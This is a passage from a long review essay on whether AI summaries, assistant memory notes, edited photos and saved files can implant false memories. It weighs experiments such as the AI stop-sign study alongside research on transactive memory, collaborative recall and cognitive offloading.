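A static summary had a much larger effect in the newest of the four experiments. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) adapted the 1978 stop-sign study to AI-written text. Participants watched a 25-second clip made with the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the clip that mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip.

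The analysis included 328 people. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. People remembered the rest of the clip well. They answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, and 96.6% correctly said that the accident happened in daylight, which the summary hadn't mentioned.

The researchers introduced the wrong sign themselves. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they removed the sentences that would have revealed which clip a summary described and inserted AI-written text from other summaries. The result therefore shows the effect a wrong detail in an AI summary can have, but not how often ChatGPT would make such a mistake or whether its actual mistakes would be as easy to believe.

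The 39-point gap overstates the harm, as the gap in the 1978 study did, because reading about the right sign probably helped people and nobody read a summary that left the sign out. The test also offered the suggested sign as an answer, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection to the standard test applies here too.

Timing may partly explain why a misleading summary worked here and hardly at all in the experiment with articles. These participants read the summary a day or two after the event, when their memory of the sign had faded. There were also far more participants, and the result depended on one small detail that many of them had probably missed.

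### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. ChatGPT wrote it in both cases. After a misleading summary, 46.3% of the people who thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. These figures come from a Russian report on the study, Хусаинов's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026).

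The label may have had a modest benefit, so Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) goes too far in describing it as offering "zero cognitive defense". If the groups were about the same size, each of these percentages comes from roughly 82 people. With so few, the data are consistent with the label helping by as much as 18 points or doing harm by as much as 12. If the label had protected nearly everyone, the effect would have been clear even in groups this small, and it wasn't.

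There is no obvious reason for the label to help much. Readers can't tell from "Written by AI" that a text contains a mistake, let alone that the mistake is about the road sign. Even a suspicious reader has nothing to check the text against if they have forgotten the sign.

Sim and colleagues also found no reliable link between the effect of the misleading summary and people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. In the robbery experiment, trust in the AI made no clear difference either, but people accepted more false details if they had less experience of chatbots or more experience of AI in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who know about AI but rarely use chatbots may not realise how often chatbots make things up. Sim and colleagues' result casts some doubt on the link with experience, though, and Chan and colleagues tested 16 characteristics, enough that one or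 two can look important by chance.

### Twenty summaries of one crash

Before the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues checked what AI systems write when nobody edits the text. They gave the two clips to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and asked each model for five summaries of each clip. They asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, without speculation. They then compared the 20 summaries with a list of 19 central details they had drawn up beforehand.

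All 20 accounts of the clip contained errors, from seven in the best to 21 in the worst. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 left out that the car hit the pedestrian. Thirteen got at least one central detail wrong, and 12 added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra cars and pedestrians. In one, the pedestrian shifted position but never entered the road.

These figures come from two nearly identical animations, two models and one set of instructions, so they are not an error rate for AI summaries in general, as the researchers point out. They are even less informative about an assistant's notes on a user, because describing a video is a different task from summarizing what somebody typed. ChatGPT's saved memories did far better when Dash and colleagues checked them against users' own messages.

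The audit is more useful for the kind of error it found, which was mostly omission. The memory experiment tested a summary that replaced one detail with another, so it doesn't show whether people who read 300 words about the clip with no mention of the collision would start to doubt that it happened. I suspect few would after so short a time, since the collision is the only dramatic event in the clip. A smaller omission might be more damaging. If an assistant's account of the dinner with Priya left out the user's apology, the user might have forgotten the apology by November and would find nothing in the account to remind them.

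Accurate AI summaries can also help people remember. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that people recalled more facts about historical events after reading AI-generated summaries than after reading human-written ones. Those readers hadn't lived through the events, so they had no memories of them for a summary to distort. Still, the accurate summaries in the stop-sign experiment probably helped some readers in a similar way.

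### Edited photographs

In the remaining experiment, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 images from daily life, news and documentaries. After an unrelated task, a quarter of them saw the same images again, and another quarter saw versions that an AI had edited, for instance by adding soldiers to a street or removing visible effects of climate change. A third quarter saw short AI-generated videos made from the original images, and the last quarter saw videos made from the edited ones. The researchers then asked everyone about the original images.

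The edited images increased false memories, and the videos of edited images increased them most, to 2.05 times the number in the control group. Confidence in the false memories was 1.19 times as high. Changes to people were the most effective in absolute terms. In the group that saw the videos, 45.3% of reported memories about such changes were false.

Part of that 45.3% has nothing to do with AI, because anyone who sees 24 pictures in a row will mix some of them up. The control group saw unaltered pictures twice and must still have been wrong about the people in them more than 20% of the time. This follows because changes to the surroundings raised errors the most, to 2.2 times the control group's figure, so changes to people must have raised them by a smaller factor.

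No group read a false description of the pictures, so the experiment can't show that images distort memory more than words do. Older studies that used invented film remakes and balloon rides suggest, if anything, that words distort it more.

Edited pictures could still be a problem for assistants that search a user's photo library, as Gemini can. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a phone that automatically removes a bystander from a photo and keeps no original. Suppose the user in the Priya example took a picture at the harbour, and the phone removed a third friend from the edge of the frame. If the user later asked who was at the dinner, the assistant might name only Priya, based on the picture. If the user then opened the picture to check, it would seem to confirm the answer. Nobody seems to have tested this combination of an edited photo and an assistant that describes it.

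### Is an AI more persuasive than a person?

The MIT Media Lab summarises its three experiments as evidence that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The experiments don't support the word "unprecedented", because none of them compared an AI with a human who gave people the same false details. Human interviewers have been planting false memories of whole childhood events since the 1990s.

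The little evidence that compares humans and AI suggests they are about equally persuasive. In the stop-sign experiment, it made no clear difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the summary. Chan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test. The participants adopted 77% of the wrong words as their own errors, and the robot's influence was comparable to a human's.

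Scale is a better reason for concern. *Synthetic Human Memories* argues that researchers in the older studies had to edit each photograph by hand, win each participant's trust and sit through the interviews, whereas AI can do all of that automatically. The argument also applies to text. The interviewers in the shopping-centre experiment could mislead only one person at a time, but an error that an assistant often makes when summarising conversations could reach many users at once, even if the assistant was no more persuasive than a stranger.

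### What is missing

So far, people appear to take up false details from AI much as older research found they do from questionnaires and written reports, and a chatbot that endorses and repeats the details makes this more likely. The basic effect is more credible because the MIT group and the separate team behind the stop-sign experiment both found it. However, none of the four experiments appears to have been independently repeated. The finding that matters most for an assistant, that a responsive chatbot does extra harm, comes from a single group, which used chatbots instructed to mislead.

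There also appears to be no published experiment in which an AI assistant gives people false details about their own lives. The participants remembered a stranger's robbery, an article, a cartoonish crash and other people's photographs. The study of AI-assisted writing by Zindulka and colleagues comes closest, because its participants had done the work they were trying to remember. They overestimated by 12 percentage points how well they could say where the ideas had come from. But they weren't remembering an event, and nobody had given them false information. The blind-implantation experiments did use events from people's own childhoods, but the false claims came in a survey rather than from an AI assistant.

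The effect on a real user's memory could be weaker or stronger than in these experiments. A quarrel with a friend is more memorable than a road sign, and the user can check what happened by asking Priya or looking at a bank statement. But in the experiments, people received the false information at most two days after the event, and the longest wait before a test was a week. In the Priya example, the assistant's reply comes after eight months, and the user may go on thinking about it for years.

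The researchers also chose false details that people might accept. An assistant's real mistakes will vary more. Some will be too absurd for the user to believe, but others will tend to sound right because the model filled in what usually happens.

The number of users who end up with a false memory depends both on how many people accept a false detail and on how often assistants bring up false details in ordinary conversations. Even a perfect measurement of acceptance would therefore not be enough to work it out. The saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined give some idea of how many false details are stored, but not of how often assistants mention them, since an entry can come up every week or go unmentioned for years.

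An experiment could fill much of this gap with little risk. People could tell an assistant about small events in their week as they happened. Months later, the assistant would describe one of those events, either accurately or with a minor detail changed or left out, and researchers would ask people what they remembered before telling them the truth. The researchers would have to wait for the details to fade, which is probably one reason nobody has done this yet.

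## What changes when two parties share the remembering?

Unlike the participants in the AI experiments, people who use an assistant with stored notes rely on it to remember things for them, much as they might rely on a husband or sister to remember a cousin's birthday. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied what happens when two people share remembering in this way. It can help both, but they can also pick up each other's mistakes and forget things the other leaves out.

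### Knowing who knows what

Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced the theory of transactive memory in 1985. In transactive memory, two parties divide the remembering, and each knows what the other knows and can ask for it. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of someone who needs candles in a blackout and doesn't know where to find them, but knows that their partner does.

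The theory has three parts. The first is a directory, which is each person's rough idea of what the other knows. The second is allocation, which settles who will remember new information, often without any discussion. If one partner pays the bills, for example, the other may not try to remember what the bank's letter said. The third is retrieval, in which someone who needs the information works out whom to ask.

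Strangers have to guess what the other person knows from things like age and sex. Couples can do better because they agree on who does what, learn each other's interests, and notice who heard a piece of news first or most recently. But if they have different ideas about who remembers what, each may leave something to the other, and neither will remember it.

Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples who had been together for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with someone from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking, expecting to take a memory test together. Every sentence had an underlined word or phrase to remember, from one of seven subjects such as food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs which person should remember each subject.

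After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, the participants separately wrote down what they remembered. The researchers counted the items that at least one member of the pair had recalled.

| Pair | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Own partner | 31.4 items | 23.8 items |
| Stranger | 27.6 items | 30.1 items |

Couples remembered more than strangers when the experimenters left them alone, and less when the experimenters imposed a plan for who would remember what. Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had a plan, which the new one disrupted. In support of this, when people rated their own knowledge of seven subjects, couples agreed on who knew more about 5.5 of them on average, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance.

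The couples' advantage without a plan was small, and the researchers call it "not particularly robust". The paper gives slightly different averages for the strangers in one place, though the pattern is the same. Nobody in the experiment asked their partner for anything, so it tested how couples divide up new information but not how they get it back from each other.

If people treat an assistant as they treat a partner, a user who expects it to keep track of their dinners may make less effort to remember them, as people may do with facts they can look up online. The disruption in the couples also suggests that a user who has learned what one assistant tends to save may assume a new assistant saves the same things, and find out months later that neither they nor the new assistant kept a detail.

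### Two people can recall less together than apart

Suppose the user and Priya each write down what they remember of the dinner. The user lists the harbour, the rain and the argument. Priya lists the harbour, the waiter, the dessert and the song that was playing. Together the lists contain six different details. If the two recalled the evening in conversation instead, they might come up with only five, which is more than either recalled alone but fewer than their separate lists contained. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

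*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* reports that researchers have found the effect with word lists, prose and pictures. Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, reports a consensus that cognitive causes matter more than social ones, such as shyness or laziness in a group. The leading explanation is that each person has their own way of working through a memory, and hearing someone else's items in a different order disrupts it. For example, the user might start at the harbour and go through the evening from there, while Priya starts with the waiter.

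An assistant's reply could cause the same disruption. The November reply starts with the falling-out, and a user who reads it first may never recall the evening in their own order. Nobody appears to have tested this with an assistant. The comparison is also imperfect, because part of the loss when two people remember together comes from each disrupting the other, while an assistant's stored notes don't change when the user talks first.

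### Taking over a partner's details

People who discuss an event may also report details they learned only from the discussion. Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two people in each pair different versions of a video of a crime, but led them to think it was the same video. Each version included some details missing from the other. Some pairs then talked about the video, and everyone took a recall test alone. *Memory conformity* (2003) reports that 71% of those who had talked mistakenly recalled at least one detail they had picked up from the discussion. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

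Each person in this experiment could truthfully describe what they had seen, so no one had to lie. Some of the 71% may have believed their partner without remembering the detail themselves.

In 2001, Henry Roediger and two colleagues introduced a related experiment in which one member of the pair is the researchers' accomplice. The two look at household scenes, such as a kitchen, and take turns recalling objects, and the accomplice deliberately names a few that weren't there. Participants later recalled more of these objects than people who had heard no such suggestion, an effect the researchers called social contagion. The effect was stronger when participants had seen the scene only briefly or when the object was typical of it, like a toaster in a kitchen. A loan is similarly typical of arguments about money, so a false suggestion that one came up might be easier to accept.

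Warnings don't reliably stop people from picking up false memories from a partner. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), the effect persisted even when the researchers told people that their partner's answers might give them false memories.

### When a partner summarises your own life

Later experiments tested people's memories of their own lives instead of a photograph of a kitchen. In *Social contagion of autobiographical memories* (Harris, Barnier and colleagues, 2017), people described four events from their lives, and a week later described them again to an accomplice. The accomplice then summarised each event back to them and inserted new details. When participants finally recalled the events alone, 30% included at least one of the inserted details.

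The accomplice had also recited some invented memories of their own, and 90% of participants included at least one detail that matched those stories. Some of these details may have been true ones that the stories reminded participants of. When an assistant fills a gap in a user's story with what usually happens, it also adds material from other people's lives, even though it has no personal experiences to describe.

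In *Contamination or Natural Variation?*, Temler, Barnier and colleagues (2020) made the procedure even more like an assistant's reply. The accomplice's summary contradicted a detail the participant had written a week earlier, such as the colour of a shirt on a first date or the building where they took an exam. The accomplice hadn't been at the event and, like an assistant, knew only what the participant had said about it.

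Ten of the 49 participants (20%) used one of the two false details in their final account, and nobody used both. Participants therefore adopted about one in ten of the false details. One participant, who changed a shirt from black to white in her account, said she had guessed both times, so she had no clear memory for the false detail to replace.

Thirty of the 48 participants (63%) also contradicted themselves on details that the accomplice hadn't altered, such as whether they ate chicken or beef. Temler and colleagues rightly warn against treating every inconsistency as a sign of outside influence. But comparing 20% with 63% doesn't show that suggestion is the weaker cause, because the accomplice changed only two details per person, while participants could contradict themselves on any of the many others in their four stories.

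This natural variation makes the user's original message valuable. If the user and the assistant disagree in November about where the dinner was, the user's story may be the one that has changed since March.

Participants who cared more about whether the accomplice liked them were more likely to accept a false detail. Only ten people accepted one, but the finding suggests that an assistant may have less influence in this respect, because most users probably don't worry much about whether it likes them. On the other hand, participants had described the event a few minutes before hearing the summary, whereas an assistant's summary can come months after the user last thought about the event.

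### Forgetting what the other person leaves out

A partner's account can affect memory even when all of it is true. If people learn word pairs such as "fruit–apple", "fruit–orange" and "vegetable–pea" and then practise recalling "apple", they later remember "apple" best. But they remember "orange" less well than "pea", although they practised neither. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-induced forgetting. The usual explanation is that recalling one fruit involves suppressing the others.

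In *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Koppel and Hirst, 2007), pairs of people studied the same material, and then one of them recalled part of it while the other listened. Afterwards, both the speaker and the listener had more trouble remembering related material that the speaker had left out. This happened with word pairs, with stories, and in ordinary conversation.

In *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012) tested this with events from people's own lives. In their first experiment, 48 strangers were paired up, and both members of each pair studied one person's memories, four for each of several cue words such as "happy" or "tragedy". One member, the speaker, then practised two of the four memories for some of the cue words, three times each, while the listener rated how relevant each memory was to them.

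Later, each person tried to recall all the memories alone. They recalled 71% of the practised memories, 56% of those whose cue word nobody had practised, and 30% of those that shared a cue word with practised memories but had not been practised themselves. The pattern was similar for speakers and listeners, regardless of whose memories they were. Further experiments found the effect in couples and in free conversation too.

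The 30% doesn't mean that people had lost these memories for good. The test came about ten minutes after the practice and allowed a minute per cue word, so the practised memories may have come to mind first and used up some of the time. The memories left out were also of separate events, and forgetting one happy day after hearing about another differs from forgetting part of a single evening. The experiments with stories are closer to the second case.

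Suppose the user apologised to Priya before leaving, and the assistant mentions only the argument each time the dinner comes up. The apology could become harder to recall, even though the assistant has said nothing false. This seems to depend on whether the user searches their own memory while reading. In one of Cuc and colleagues' experiments, listeners showed the effect when they checked whether the speaker was accurate, but not when they judged how fluently the speaker talked. So a user who checks a reply against their own memory could catch a false detail but still find an omitted one harder to recall later.

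But a partial account can also serve as a reminder. Abel and Bäuml (2015) found that a speaker's selective recall helped listeners remember the rest when they no longer had in mind the setting in which they learned the material. That condition may fit a user after eight months better than someone ten minutes after a study session. Without an experiment, it is hard to say whether the November reply would make the apology harder or easier to recall.

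### Partners who help

Some couples remember more together than apart. In a study by Barnier, Priddis and colleagues, *Reaping what they sow*, 20 older couples in long marriages recalled events both alone and with their spouse, and gave more details of the events together. In *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018) contrast such successes with the usual finding that young strangers impair each other's recall.

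Not every couple benefits from remembering together. *Memory and ageing*, a summary by the research centre CCD of work by Celia Harris and others, reports that spouses did better when they gave each other cues, repeated what the other had said and kept the mood positive. They recalled less together when they disagreed or corrected each other, though this may not have affected what each remembered later.

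An assistant could easily give cues, repeat the user's words and stay positive, which may help the user remember more, but not necessarily more accurately. Stone and colleagues cite research in which people in close relationships were more prone to false memories than strangers when they remembered together. A sister who interrupts with "no, it was the bill" may reduce the number of details recalled, but she also corrects the story.

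Parents help children remember too. The developmental psychologist Robyn Fivush and her colleagues have studied how parents talk with young children about things they did together. Some parents ask open questions about a day at the zoo and build on whatever the child says. Others ask for one particular fact and repeat the question until they get it. Children whose parents use the first style tend to tell fuller stories about their own lives.

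The parallel with an assistant is loose, because the parent was usually at the zoo and knows whether there was an elephant, and an adult user already knows how to tell a story. Still, an assistant could ask the user about the dinner before describing it.

### Is an assistant a partner or a store?

Wegner and colleagues write that each partner cultivates the other "as an external memory aid", so an assistant could be both an aid and a partner. Like a spouse, it takes in new information without being asked, answers questions in ordinary language and offers reminders. It may also be able to affect how someone remembers an event without having lived through it, since the accomplices who summarised other people's first dates influenced those people without having been there.

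The directory is harder to find. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. Participants knew what the AI was good at but felt that it knew little about them, and one said that opening a new chat was "always like a restart". They also described the AI as passive and said it rarely offered a different opinion. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no lasting record of what its human partner knows.

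That conclusion doesn't fit an assistant with its memory switched on, which may have a long profile of the user. Now the user is the one who lacks a directory, because they can't list everything the assistant has stored. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a way for assistants within a company to share what they have learned, lists as an advantage that AI can record people's experience without anyone choosing what to keep. This may save a company work, but in Wegner's theory each partner needs to know roughly what the other has taken on, and a user who didn't choose what to keep has little idea what the assistant has stored.

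*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholarly work with AI, found that the conditions for transactive memory did not arise. The person had to keep track of the project over time, while the AI mostly restated what it was given. Akgun and Toker (2026) are more willing to apply the theory. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, they surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye, using questions adapted from research on human teams. Experience with AI was linked to critical thinking only through dividing work with the AI and reworking its output. The survey measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question and can't show cause and effect. It also relied on students' own accounts of how they work with AI, so it can't establish whether the AI does a partner's share of the remembering.

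All four of these works concern jobs or studies, and none tests what people remember about their own lives. For those memories, the most important difference is that an assistant wasn't there. Priya is a second witness if she says the argument was about the rent, but an assistant that says it was about a loan is relying on the user's own message from March, with its own additions. Its agreement with the user shouldn't make them more confident, any more than rereading a diary entry would.

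An assistant's tendency to agree makes this worse. A spouse who remembers an evening differently will often say so. An assistant could also point out when the user's new account conflicts with their old message, but if the message doesn't mention a detail, the assistant has no memory of its own to check it against.

It makes sense to judge an assistant's statements about the past like a stored record, by asking what went in and whether anyone changed it. But the assistant's influence on the user's memory may be closer to a human partner's, because it selects what to mention and rewords it. Users may underestimate this influence if they think of the assistant as a diary. Thinking of it as a friend carries a different risk, which is that they may mistake its answers for a second opinion.

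An assistant can also help two people recall something they both experienced. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *REMINI*, built a chatbot that guides two people through a happy memory they share, asking each of them for details and feelings. They tested it with 24 pairs of partners, friends or relatives. People told more detailed stories and felt closer to each other with it than with a simpler chatbot that only offered prompts. The extra details weren't necessarily correct, and a quarrel would be harder to discuss than a happy memory. But if the user and Priya tried it, Priya could say what the argument had been about.

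## Does storing memories outside the head weaken them?

Psychologists have tested whether people remember less when computer files, search engines or cameras keep the information for them. People tend to remember less of what they expect to look up later, although one famous part of the evidence has not held up. Psychologists have also secretly altered people's files, and most people accepted the changes.

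### Deciding what to write down

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note or a device, to reduce mental work. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define it more broadly as any physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

People offload more when a task would otherwise take a lot of mental effort. They also decide based on how good they think their memory is, and they can be wrong about that, according to the highlights of the review in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. They may underrate their memory and write down things they would have remembered anyway, or overrate it and forget something at the supermarket because they didn't bring a list.

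How reliable the aid seems also matters. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, describe an experiment in which people could rotate a shape in their heads or by turning a knob. They used the knob less when the researchers told them it was less reliable than it really was.

People often don't know what an assistant has saved. If the user in the Priya example assumes the harbour is in the notes, they have no reason to write it down anywhere else.

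### The Google effect

The best-known evidence that offloading weakens memory comes from *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would save what they typed recalled less of it afterwards than those who believed it would be erased. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. *Internet use, users, and cognition* raises the possibility that this is partly because a folder name is short and easy to remember.

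Another experiment in the same paper tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", which Sparrow and colleagues took as a sign that they were already thinking of the internet.

A large project published in 2018 repeated this experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the project had shown people the same words repeatedly and used computer terms that had become outdated since the original experiment in 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, tried again with new words and no repetition. In the 89 people he analysed, reaction times after hard questions were almost the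 same for internet words (821 milliseconds) and other words (825). The overall results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 paper, and it failed. Neither replication attempt repeated the experiments on typing and saving, so the failure doesn't discredit the whole paper. Pereira and colleagues cite several later studies in which people who expected to have their notes during a test recalled less than people who didn't.

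The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. But the comparisons measured very different outcomes, including memory, brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence. The results ranged from 0.85 standard deviations in the opposite direction to an implausible 4.38 in the expected one. This average therefore doesn't show how much someone will forget because they saved a note.

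These experiments may not be a good guide to how people remember a dinner with a friend either. The participants were looking at facts they might have tried to learn. People don't usually try to memorize a dinner, so there is less deliberate effort for a saved note to replace.

### Photographs and saved files

Experiments with cameras are closer to ordinary life. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Henkel took students around an art museum and had them photograph some objects and only look at others. The next day they remembered the photographed objects less well. But when they had zoomed in on part of an object, they remembered it about as well as the objects they had only looked at.

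Offloading may not be the explanation. In 2018 Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm found a similar loss even when people didn't expect to keep the photos, so using the camera may have distracted them. Photography can also help memory. In a 2017 study by Alixandra Barasch and colleagues, museum visitors who could choose what to photograph remembered more of what they saw than visitors without a camera, but less of what they heard on the audio guide.

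Saving one thing can also make it easier to learn the next. Pereira and colleagues describe three experiments from 2015 in which Storm and Sean Stone had people study one list of words in a computer file and then a second list in another. People remembered the second list better if they believed the computer had saved the first, probably because the first list interfered less. The benefit disappeared when people had found saving to be unreliable.

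### An extra word in the file

A saved file can mislead people if its contents are wrong. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When the file reappeared, they used it to write down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each one. The first three rounds ran normally, but in the fourth, a researcher added a word to the file while the screen was dark.

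All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of 0%, so not all of them believed they had heard it. Those 19 may have thought they were supposed to copy the file. But when the added word was in the middle of the list, students were 79% confident in it on average, and only 28% of them could pick it out after the researchers said they might have added a word.

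Two further experiments tested what students remembered without the file. The students saw words one at a time and said whether each was on the final list they had heard.

| Type of word | Accepted, second experiment (40 students) | Accepted, third experiment (120 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file | 60% | 48% |
| On the previous list | 40% | 35% |
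| Not on any list | 2.5% | 4% |

Students had heard and typed the words from the previous list, so accepting one of those words meant remembering it but not where it came from. They accepted the added word more often than those words, but the difference was not reliable in either experiment after a correction for the number of comparisons. Students may therefore have correctly remembered seeing the added word in the file and wrongly concluded that they had also heard it. This is a source-monitoring error. The user in the Priya example would make the same error if they read "loan" in the assistant's reply and later remembered it as part of the evening.

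Students seem to have sensed that something was different. In the third experiment, those who accepted a word added to the middle of the file took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in that position.

Pereira and colleagues repeated the procedure, but told some people about the added word before giving them one more list. In an online experiment with 160 people, the share of this group who reported an added word fell from 78% to 41%. Among people who weren't told, it fell only from 65% to 58%. The people who were told still reported about 90% of the real words the researchers used for comparison, so they hadn't become suspicious of every word.

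In another experiment, Pereira and colleagues warned half of the participants in advance that they wouldn't have the file during the test. These people were less likely to accept an added word when they did get the file, probably because they had tried harder to learn the list. If so, offloading makes people remember less of what they saved, which also makes them less able to notice when it changes.

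### An altered version of your own answer

An assistant's record contains a user's descriptions of events as well as single words. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) tested what happens when someone alters such a description. People watched a slideshow in which a man steals a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales. Later they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points. For example, someone who had said the thief was 5 feet 10 inches tall might read that they had said 6 feet. To make sure people took in each answer, Cochran asked a further question about it, such as the brand of the thief's jacket. After another break, they answered the original questions again.

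In the 165 people he analysed, the altered answers shifted about one point towards the false version on average, while the other seven didn't shift in either direction. When people changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the false version 81.5% of the time. Seeing their real answers again may have helped people keep the other seven steady, but it can't explain why the altered ones moved mostly towards the false version.

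Half of the participants read that the answers came from someone else. The altered answers influenced them at least as much as the other half, and more on one of the two measures. Cochran suggests that people can sometimes tell when a record misquotes them, but not when it misquotes a stranger. So "you told me" isn't always the most persuasive way to introduce a false detail, although people in the blind-implantation experiments may have found false claims convincing because they thought the claims were their own.

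Noticing a change seems to offer some protection. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment, published in 2016, in which people saw a man steal a car stereo and then picked him out of six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different face and presented it as the one they had picked. Over half of these people didn't notice. When they saw the photographs again, 54% of those who had missed the switch changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. But the people who missed it probably remembered the thief less well to begin with, so they might have changed their choice more often anyway.

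Similar experiments have used facts about people's own lives. In one, people rated how often they had psychological symptoms such as unpleasant thoughts. Researchers then raised two of the ratings and asked people to explain the higher figures. Sixty-three percent accepted both changes, and a week later they rated those symptoms higher than the ones the researchers had left alone. In another, people answered questions about misdeeds such as shoplifting, and researchers changed some answers from "never" to "sometimes". People missed about 15% of the changes when they saw their answers in the same session. In a follow-up with a week's gap, 36% failed to notice.

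Cochran and colleagues also discuss a 2003 murder case in which somebody shot Sheryl Hilde and killed her husband at a campsite. In hospital, medicated and unable to speak, she failed to pick Samuel Lawson out of a line-up, but police then asked her leading questions until her answers identified him. Weeks later she had no memory of that interview. After reviewing her answers, she came to remember Lawson as the gunman, and at his trial she said she "always knew it was him". A court convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. The case shows how a person can forget giving an answer and still treat it as evidence, though it can't prove that the record changed her memory.

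### From altered files to misquotation

The experiments with added words and altered answers are among the closest laboratory matches to an assistant that misquotes its user. The participants had made the record themselves, most of what they got back was right, and nobody pointed out the change. In the Priya example, "loan" likewise appears in a sentence that correctly mentions the dinner and the harbour.

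An assistant's mistakes are probably harder to spot than errors in a file, because assistants normally paraphrase. People who opened their file expected to see the exact words they had typed, so an unfamiliar word was a reason for suspicion. A user who doesn't recognise "loan" in an assistant's reply may take it for a rewording of something they did say. But the user may remember a quarrel with a friend well enough to object.

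The researchers also made their changes deliberately, which could happen to real records too. *Securely storing and sharing memory cues in memory augmentation systems* (2019) warns that attackers could change what people remember by adding, removing or editing the images in a memory aid, and presents a camera that protects its recordings from such tampering. But this protection wouldn't catch the mistake about the loan, because the assistant made it when writing the note.

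### Aids for people with memory loss

Without a record, even an imperfect one, someone with a failing memory may not remember an event at all. SenseCam is a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures automatically. Looking through the pictures later can help people with memory impairment recall what happened (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026, *REMORA*). In a 2007 case, a woman with severe amnesia regularly reviewed the pictures with her husband and remembered more of the events than when they reviewed a written diary. It is hard to know how much of this was memory of the events and how much was memory of the pictures.

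Jawaid and colleagues have designed a voice assistant, also called REMORA, which runs on an ordinary phone or web browser. With the speakers' consent, it records and transcribes a conversation and identifies who said what. A language model picks out things the user may need later, such as an appointment or where someone put the keys. REMORA stores a short summary of each, along with the exact words, the speaker, the time and a link to that part of the transcript.

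When the user asks a question, REMORA searches for matching words, similar meanings, the people and objects involved, and the time or place. It needs several search methods because a question like "What did she say yesterday?" contains almost no topic to search for. Each method ranks the records it finds, and a record gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each method that finds it. If one method ranks a record first and another ranks it third, its score is 1/61 + 1/63, about 0.032. A record that only one method finds can score at most 1/61, about 0.016.

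A language model then answers using only the highest-scoring records and links to the original conversation. If the records don't support an answer, REMORA is supposed to reply that the memory isn't available. The language model currently determines whether there is enough evidence, but Jawaid and colleagues want to add a rule to make the system refuse automatically when no record scores high enough.

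The researchers tested only parts of this. Ten people with memory difficulties had short, scripted conversations while REMORA was running, then asked it about details. Direct questions usually worked, but background noise and overlapping speech caused problems. The researchers also wrote 250 test questions, 70 of them about things nobody had said, but they haven't yet reported the results, so there are no figures for how often REMORA invents an answer or wrongly refuses to give one.

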